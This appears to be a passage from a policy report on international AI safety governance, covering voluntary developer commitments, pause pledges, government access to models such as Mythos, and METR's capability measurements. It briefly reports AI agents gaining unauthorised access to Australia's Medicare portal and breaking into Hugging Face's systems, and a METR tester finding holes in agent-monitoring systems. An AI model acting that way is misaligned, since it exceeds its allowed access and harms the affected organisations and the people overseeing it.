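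Verdier thought that reciprocity between pairs of countries might be more promising than large networks. As a pair, the British and Canadian governments have only two positions to reconcile, and they can exchange sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. The whole Network has no comparable channel, because members such as Japan and Kenya are outside that partnership.

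But it is hard to tell what either country would recognise, since neither requires frontier developers to pass a test before release. Recognition could still matter in government purchasing, for example if a Canadian department accepted a British security assessment of an AI product.

The announcement also sets no deadline and names no standard. The two governments promise regular exchanges about evaluation methods, but are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated tests. If both governments used a shared specification in their own contracts, that would be good evidence of adoption. If their standards bodies also took it to ISO, other members could vote on it, including those that didn't help write it.

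## Checking whether developers do what they promised

Before most of these laws existed, governments asked frontier developers for voluntary promises. Companies have now had two to three years to keep them, which is long enough to check whether they have.

### Three sets of promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gave the White House eight commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised to:

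- let insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect model weights from theft;
- reward people who report flaws;
- mark AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and can't do;
- study risks to society;
- use AI on large problems such as climate change.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor the companies' commitments.

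At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to state the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and how the company would stay below it. If a company couldn't reduce the risk enough, it promised not to develop or release the model. Companies set their own thresholds, and the text assigns no outside body to check them.

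The G7 governments published a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, through talks known as the Hiroshima AI Process. It recommends 11 actions, on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident reporting. The G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor use of the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Companies don't sign the code, but since February 2025 they have been able to answer a standard questionnaire about their practices. The OECD publishes and analyses the answers but does not inspect the companies.

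### Publishing a framework

Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published a framework, and the deadline seems to have worked. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024), by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, could compare only three detailed policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in early February 2025, just before or during the summit. The December 2025 version of METR's report counted twelve frameworks and 20 signatories. The EU was about to ask for something similar, so companies might have written these documents anyway, but that doesn't explain why several appeared within days of the summit.

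Ten months after the deadline, eight signatories had still published nothing that METR counted. Two of them, Mistral and China's Z.ai, had no public framework in June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Mistral, which came last in the index, replied that the method did not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This may be a fair complaint about measures that assume a company still controls its model after release, but Mistral had promised a framework at Seoul, and Meta wrote one while it was releasing downloadable models.

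Other companies published late or not at all. xAI released a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but didn't finish it until August. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, published a safety report about three weeks later, and said the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

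Under the White House commitments, companies promised to report on all new "significant" releases, but each company decides which releases are significant, so whether it has kept its promise can depend on how it defines that word. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google answered that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the British institute, had examined the model. An independent body with access to the records could have settled the dispute, but the Seoul commitments did not create one.

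### Agreeing on what a framework contains

A company can publish a framework with very little in it. METR therefore looked for nine elements in the twelve policies.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
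| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation in tests | 7 |

Only six companies have policies that contain all nine elements. They are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they include the three that had detailed policies in August 2024. So the Seoul deadline led more companies to publish frameworks, but several of the newer frameworks were less complete than the early ones. The most common elements are also the easiest to promise, since a company can update its policy or describe its oversight without delaying a model.

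Companies also define their thresholds in different ways. Most describe them in words, but METR found that xAI and Magic, an AI coding company, relied heavily on benchmark scores. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological risk concerns how much more a model helps a novice than the tools available in 2021 did. Microsoft's highest threshold partly concerns help for an expert trying to create a highly dangerous new threat.

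The companies didn't all look for the same dangers. At the end of 2025, G42's policy covered biological threats and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned models.

### Acting on the promises

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of developers' conduct. They turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and searched the public documents of all 16 signatories up to the end of 2024 for answers. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed in about 76% of the 480 cases. The whole team settled the rest.

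The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

The overall average is a little generous, because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for the commitment to mark such content. The 16 companies earned about 256 of 480 points in total and 59 of the 64 points for marking. Without that commitment, the average would be

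(256 − 59) / (480 − 64) = 47%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Only the lower figure can be right, because there were three questions and no company got full marks. Each of the other five companies therefore scored at most two-thirds, so the average could be at most 5 × (2/3) / 16, or about 21%.

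A zero can mislead because it meant only that the researchers had found no public evidence, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. High scores can mislead too. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the American institute's consortium, but only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

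The Future of Life Institute covers fewer companies but has more recent evidence. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The index also records what happened to the Seoul promise.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Public framework | Framework in use | Grade for frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
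| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Substantially | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | In progress | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | In progress | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Substantially | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | In progress | D | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | n/a | D− | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | No | n/a | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | n/a | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | n/a | F | F |

Among the four companies without a framework, the two that signed at Seoul got the same grades as the two that didn't. The column on use is weaker evidence than the one on publication, because Anthropic's entry comes from its own answer to a survey. A modest framework is also easier to put into practice than a demanding one.

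Small differences in the grades mean little. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims. Two of the indicators reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence for now. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got lower grades than in the previous edition and only Meta got a higher one, but the institute had also added two indicators and a new expert.

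Some of its specific findings are more useful than the grades. No company had run controlled trials of how much its current flagship model helped people do harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. It also reported having no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body of serious incidents, although California's law already required it to do so. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had successfully shared information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it did not reveal which members or what kind of information.

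The Hiroshima reports are harder to use as evidence of conduct, because companies describe their own practices. OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed answers from 20 organisations, and OECD (2025) reported that many of them use increasingly sophisticated methods to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial tests. But a company can make its tests sound better than they are.

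Participation was also uneven. By June 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had submitted reports, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, though all three are based in G7 countries. The OECD has since opened the questionnaire to a wider range of companies, including those that only use AI systems. At the relaunch, more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, according to IT-Online. The number of reports could therefore rise sharply without any new information about frontier developers.

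### What the chemical industry's promises achieved

None of these studies can show whether the promises changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues scored each company once, and only companies that had signed. Researchers could better test the effect of promises in the chemical industry, because American plants had to report their toxic emissions every year whether or not their owners had joined the industry's voluntary programme.

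The main American chemical association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members had to adopt codes on pollution, plant safety and other subjects. But the association did not require outside audits at first, and through the 1990s it expelled nobody for ignoring the codes.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions were falling across the industry, so members' figures alone would have made the programme look successful.

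Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a companion study, they found that membership greatly reduced accidents. One possible explanation is that the public notices explosions and blames the whole industry for them, but rarely notices when a plant's emissions fall too slowly. If AI companies respond in the same way, they will work hardest to prevent failures that make headlines.

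The association began requiring outside certification in 2005, after the period that these studies cover. Evidence on outside audits also comes from ISO 14001, an environmental management standard similar in design to ISO/IEC 42001. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that American plants with an ISO 14001 certificate had cut their emissions more than similar plants without one. This suggests that audits can help even without heavy penalties, though managers who seek a certificate may care more about pollution to begin with.

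### The pledges to pause

The most demanding promise in the safety frameworks was to stop work on a model if the company could not make it safe enough. Anthropic made such a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the third version, in force since 24 February 2026, replaced it with a commitment to consider a pause under conditions that depend on competitors. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

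The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. At Seoul, all four companies had promised not to develop or release a model whose risks they couldn't bring below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors did. Because the companies set their own thresholds, they can change them to avoid openly breaking this promise.

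These exceptions had been spreading for some time. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic allowed for lower safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without them. OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

There is a reasonable argument for such exceptions. In the game of costly checks, a company that holds back alone gets the worst payoff, and the world may be no safer if a less careful company takes the lead. A promise to stop if others stop is also more believable than a promise to stop whatever happens, and it could help companies reach the outcome they all prefer. But others have to know exactly what would trigger it. In mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind expressed support for a possible joint pause. According to the Future of Life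 Institute, the proposals required companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. The proposals did not specify what would start or end the pause, or who would decide.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies would file dated plans for specific emergencies, stating the trigger and the response. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act. In terms of the condition qF > 1, a clear trigger would make a breach easier to detect, and the bond would be a penalty. The proposal is tentative, and companies would probably resist it because vague plans leave them free to respond to rivals.

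Laws may also make companies more careful about what they promise. California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company could be fined for breaking a promise it didn't have to make. This risk probably wasn't the main reason for Anthropic's change, because the company has a separate compliance framework for its duties under Californian and EU law.

Companies can still pause development without having firmly pledged to. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a new model after internal safety tests. OpenAI gave something up each time, which counts in its favour. But the August pause came after the harm, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

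### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company) whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay, but the news agency ANI reported no matching pledge from him.

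The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can check a company's own tests, apply different methods, or provide extra staff and expertise. An embedded evaluator who did only the last of these would help the company without holding it to its promises. The Forum also acknowledges that its members take different approaches and that no technical standards yet exist for evaluating frontier capabilities, which makes outside assessments hard to compare.

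Some earlier work at Anthropic shows what closer access can achieve. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR also reviewed parts of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes about its models. The Future of Life Institute's experts still criticised Anthropic for having no independent audit. That criticism is consistent with METR's account, because METR examined particular systems and documents and did not check whether the company followed its whole framework.

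There is little public evidence so far that the September pledges have changed anything. METR lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, in partnership with Anthropic, on 22 September. But METR has done such evaluations with developers since 2023, so this one doesn't show that Anthropic has changed the terms of evaluators' access. Better evidence would be a published agreement that named the evaluators, described their access and let them publish criticism without the company's permission.

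On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for AI safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by companies to police themselves.

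The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because an auditor could report on what a company does and not just on what it has published. It also includes Meta and xAI, which had stayed out of the Hiroshima reports. Trump promised to name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". No company seems to have published an audit under the accord by early November. An auditor would need more than five weeks to examine a frontier developer properly, so this is not yet a failure, but by then the companies could have announced whom they had hired, what the auditor would check and whether the public would see the report.

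## Allowing for the small number of developers and the states that host them

The White House accord needed only six company signatures to cover the best-known American developers, while a similar agreement among the world's banks would need hundreds. Members of the Network could therefore settle a question with a handful of firms, but most members have no jurisdiction over any of them.

### How concentrated the industry is

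There is no official list of frontier developers. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute graded nine leading companies: five American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and one French (Mistral). Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is subject mainly to American law.

Computing power is even more concentrated. Five American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, have about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). An American company may build a data centre in Norway, so ownership and location can differ. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States hosted about 75% of the capacity in their dataset and China about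 15%. That leaves roughly 10% for the rest of the world, including the nine members of the Network other than the United States, though the data end in early 2025 and cover only part of the world's machines.

### Why a small number helps and why it hurts

A small group is more likely to comply fully with an agreement. If each developer has a 90% chance of keeping a promise, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 59% with five developers (0.9⁵) but only 0.5% with fifty (0.9⁵⁰). Five companies are also much easier to monitor than fifty.

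One company's practice can also affect users in many countries, because developers sell much the same model in most countries. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a British parliamentary committee how they would respond if the UK's AI Security Institute or intelligence services found a model dangerous. Anthropic's representative said it would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing, and OpenAI's said it could halt training or release. If the companies keep their word, one institute's finding could protect users in Nairobi and Seoul. But the companies would judge the evidence themselves, and both warned that they can't always switch off a model that another firm hosts.

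With so few leading developers, each has something close to a veto, because an agreement that leaves out one of five has a very large gap. The host state's veto is stronger because it can decide for several developers at once. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of refusing an institute access in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If one government decides for all five and has the same 10% chance of refusing, the chance that the institute loses all access is 10%.

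Americans can fairly reply that their companies would bear most of the burden of common rules. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, urged the United States to lead the Network because its practices would mainly affect American firms. It also said shared definitions would spare those firms from having to prove safety by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions.

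### What the American and British institutes can obtain

The United States and Britain get early access to AI models through voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to submit models for testing before release, as ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported. Microsoft's British agreement covers research on evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them. A month later, President Trump ordered American agencies to seek agreements to test models up to 30 days before wider release. He had shelved an earlier draft that reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*.

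These agreements don't guarantee much time. The British institute had less than a week with one Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out. They distinguish three depths of access:

- *Black-box:* evaluators send prompts and read the outputs.
- *Grey-box:* they also see some internal values, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
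- *White-box:* they can examine the model's internal workings fully and retrain it.

An institute without early access can test a model only after its release, using the version sold to the public. Charnock and colleagues explain that this version's safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and that limits on use may leave evaluators with too few attempts for a reliable result.

Most other Network members seem to be in roughly this position. Microsoft's plans for working with them through the Network cover priorities and methods but not early copies of its models. The first two joint exercises used models that anyone can download, and the United States is not listed among the participants in the third.

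The European Union's AI Office is better placed because of its legal powers. But the AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a provider puts on the European market, so a developer that keeps a model off that market may have no obligations to the AI Office for it. The EU's Code of Practice also provides for evaluators to have "appropriate" access without defining what is appropriate.

### Who got Claude Mythos

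Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it publicly, because the model was unusually good at finding security holes in software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first. The British institute tested the model and published an assessment within about a week, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

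ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026) reported that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June. The company did not name them, so the table relies partly on press reports.

| Network member | Reported position in early June 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | The government and most of the first 50 or so organisations already had access |
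| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute had tested the model in April |
| Australia | Its signals intelligence agency welcomed access for government and companies |
| European Union | Anthropic had invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| France, Japan, South Korea | Press reports listed them among the new countries |
| Canada, Kenya, Singapore | The same reports did not list them, but the lists were incomplete |

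Anthropic wanted most of these recipients to use the model to repair software, not to evaluate the model itself. An intelligence agency gains a lot from a powerful tool for finding its own weaknesses, but the country's AI safety institute may learn nothing about the model's risks.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company cut off all customers to avoid difficulties in complying, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early users of Mythos Preview, including the security firm Dragos, kept their access, but ENISA was shut out.

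American organisations regained access first. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that on 26 June the US government allowed more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5. The government lifted the order four days later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut global safety and governance.

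The Network's members discussed the order when they met in Seoul in July. South Korea's institute head told Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, that delegates had asked for earlier access to relevant American government information before any similar action. This modest request doesn't seem to have achieved much. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only, and for the first time the British institute did not get an Anthropic model. Nine days later, Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 after more than three months of negotiation, but would not get 5.1 either.

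The White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official justified this by saying the companies were American, and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Yet the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September, according to a government spokesperson in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. American officials may have finished testing that model before the British institute began.

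Washington dropped the request in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reported that Narayan was confident of testing the latest models but told Bloomberg that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* named Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models being tested at the time. By December the institute had also published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its usual safeguards off (The Straits Times, *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, 2026), a test that an ordinary customer could not have run.

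The small number of developers helped in April, when one company's cooperation let one institute warn many governments about a new danger. It also meant that a single letter in June could interrupt access almost everywhere. Britain got its access back through direct talks with Washington, and there is no sign that the Network's mission statement or guidance helped.

### How long a government waits to hear of an incident

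Governments without a developer of their own may also depend on foreign companies for news of accidents. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, and that the prime minister disclosed it on 23 September. The disclosure came at least 85 days after the access.

The time OpenAI took to notify the government is a different interval, which runs from the company's discovery of the access to its first notice. That delay could have been up to 114 days if OpenAI discovered the access at once and told Canberra just before the disclosure, or a few hours if it found out only in September. An incident report therefore needs separate dates for the event, its discovery and the notice to the affected government, so that readers can tell whether the developer was slow to detect the event or slow to report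 it.

President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A report to the US government would not automatically reach the Australian government. Network members could agree to pass such reports to any affected government within a fixed number of hours.

### China outside the Network

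China hosts the second-largest group of leading developers but is not a member of the Network, and it has started its own initiatives instead. President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Chinese research bodies formed an association in early 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

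Researchers from the two sides do work together. The participants in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include people from Alibaba and Shanghai AI Lab and from the British institute, OpenAI and Anthropic. They may have been able to take part because their participation doesn't commit any government.

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese wrote "AI". Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that, before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected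 the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

Together, the two governments host eight of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. If they agreed on a test, it would matter more than anything the other nine Network members could agree on among themselves, and those members would have had no say in it. But the dialogue has produced little in writing. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

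### The British approach to "middle powers"

Britain has tried to reduce its dependence by working with other countries in a similar position. In April 2026 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, named France, Germany and Canada as partners on AI security, and said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's test of Mythos. The government has since promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In September Canada brought together like-minded ministers to strengthen cooperation on AI safety, as the Cabinet Office noted when Britain and Canada renewed their partnership.

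These countries can share expertise, money and test results, but not access that they don't have themselves. Kendall also stressed that the approach should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States, which shows how limited Britain's freedom is. If Britain passed an American model's test results to Germany without permission, it might not get access to the next one.

### Four ways to organise membership and access

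In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed three tiers of membership. Core members, with established institutes, would vote and see all shared material. Associates would join working groups without a vote, and observers, including companies and universities, would contribute to particular projects. Selected Chinese organisations could enter as associates or observers, which would let the Network hear from China's researchers without giving them sensitive findings.

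Under this proposal, countries in the lower tiers might resent their rank and have less reason to do the work. Adan and colleagues also suggested permanent places in a small secretariat, probably for the British and American institutes. That made sense in 2024, but it would now give a permanent place to the member whose government restricted everyone else's access. A member's tier could instead depend on what it shares, so an institute that stopped contributing results would lose its place.

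Institutes could pool their access by sending one joint team. Ten institutes that each wanted to test the models of five developers would need 50 agreements, while a joint team would need five. Developers would save staff time, and members without any early access would gain the most. A single long test could also replace several rushed ones. Charnock and colleagues describe external assessments that range from less than a week to more than 20 working days, and the longer ones leave evaluators time to design new tests and repair faulty ones.

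But companies may be less willing to cooperate if they know their results will circulate, as Adan and colleagues warned, and governments may refuse to share findings about cyberattacks with all ten members. The researchers thought the most sensitive methods might have to stay among countries that already exchange intelligence. Temporary accounts and records of every action can reduce the risk of leaks. None of this would help against an order like the one of 12 June, which would have barred the foreign members of a joint team even if they had worked in San Francisco. A pool would need written permission from the American government before the test began, and preferably a promise of notice before that permission was withdrawn.

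Under mutual recognition of test results, Canada could accept a British result and learn about a model it couldn't obtain itself. Recognition could also fit the US government's wish to test first, because allies could rely on the American result while they waited for the model.

However, they would have to trust that result. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has declined to publish its AI security framework, and that organisations from the left and the right have jointly asked for its release. A foreign institute can't sensibly recognise a test whose method it hasn't seen. An American test for threats to American systems may also miss weaknesses in Korean or Swahili. Since most members require no test before release, recognition would probably have to start with government purchasing, perhaps between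 Britain and Canada.

Several governments could jointly refuse to allow the sale of a frontier model until one of them had tested it. Medicines regulators obtain their evidence this way. Of these options, only this one gives a developer a commercial reason to cooperate when its own government is indifferent.

Suppose a developer earns $200 million a year in each country, and the test would cost it $500 million in delay and staff time. A country that demanded the test alone would probably lose access to the model. If three countries demanded it together, the developer would risk losing $600 million a year by refusing, so it would do better to comply. But each of the three would then be tempted to waive the test and get the model first, as in the game of costly checks.

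Mythos also shows that a threat to refuse a model can be weak. Anthropic was already restricting version 5.1 to the United States, and European officials were lobbying for access because their defenders wanted the model. The US government might also respond to joint conditions with tariffs or export controls, given President Trump's hostility to "globalist" plans for AI. A condition on sales would not cover a model that a company is still training or uses only internally. Governments would need separate rules for those stages, and only the United States and China could easily enforce them on the leading developers.

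## Keeping agreed methods current while AI changes

An institute with early access to a model still needs a test hard enough to challenge that model. The Network launched in November 2024 and completed its first guidance on testing 20 months later, in July 2026. Developers replaced their leading models several times in between. The faster AI changes, the more this delay matters. The best-known measure of that speed comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

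### How METR measures progress

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

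A simplified version of the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + t/h),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon. On this curve, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) put the doubling time of AI time horizons at 7 months, possibly shortening to 4 months in 2024. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months.

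| Interval | Months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the Network's preliminary consensus to its first guidance | 7 | 3.4 times | 2 times |
| From the Network's launch to its first guidance | 20 | 32 times | 7 times |
| A typical ISO project | 36 | 512 times | 35 times |

The 7-month figure is a fairer measure of the Network's drafting time. Members reached their preliminary consensus in December 2025, according to NIST (2026), and had spent part of the previous year on the joint exercises that provided the basis for it. A model with a one-hour horizon at the start of an ISO project would have a 512-hour horizon at the end, or about 13 weeks of full-time work, though this extrapolates far beyond anything METR has measured.

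### How far to trust the arithmetic

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who attempt them have about as much context as a new employee. Models do worse on messier tasks. METR found that time horizons grew at similar rates in other fields, but their lengths differed widely.

METR also ran short of difficult tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the next version of the suite had 31 long tasks, but that METR had timed people on only five of them. Since May 2026, METR has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

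Forecasters have had trouble keeping up too. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. A month later it was about 12 hours, set by a model released two and a half months after the previous record holder.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) provides the newest evidence, from METR's latest tests, which include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,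 and its staff considered none of those evaluations useful. So the Network can't yet expect models to design replacements for its old tests.

Progress on real work may also be slower than the benchmark suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark-based estimates with data from inside two AI companies. He estimates that models can complete, with 80% reliability, real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI (after his own adjustments) and nine minutes long at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

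A constant gap of that size would not affect the table, because a horizon that is always 33 times too long still doubles at the right speed. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, the table overstates how quickly methods for testing real work go out of date. His evidence covers only five months at one company, however, and tests built from benchmark tasks will still go out of date at the rate of the benchmark trend.

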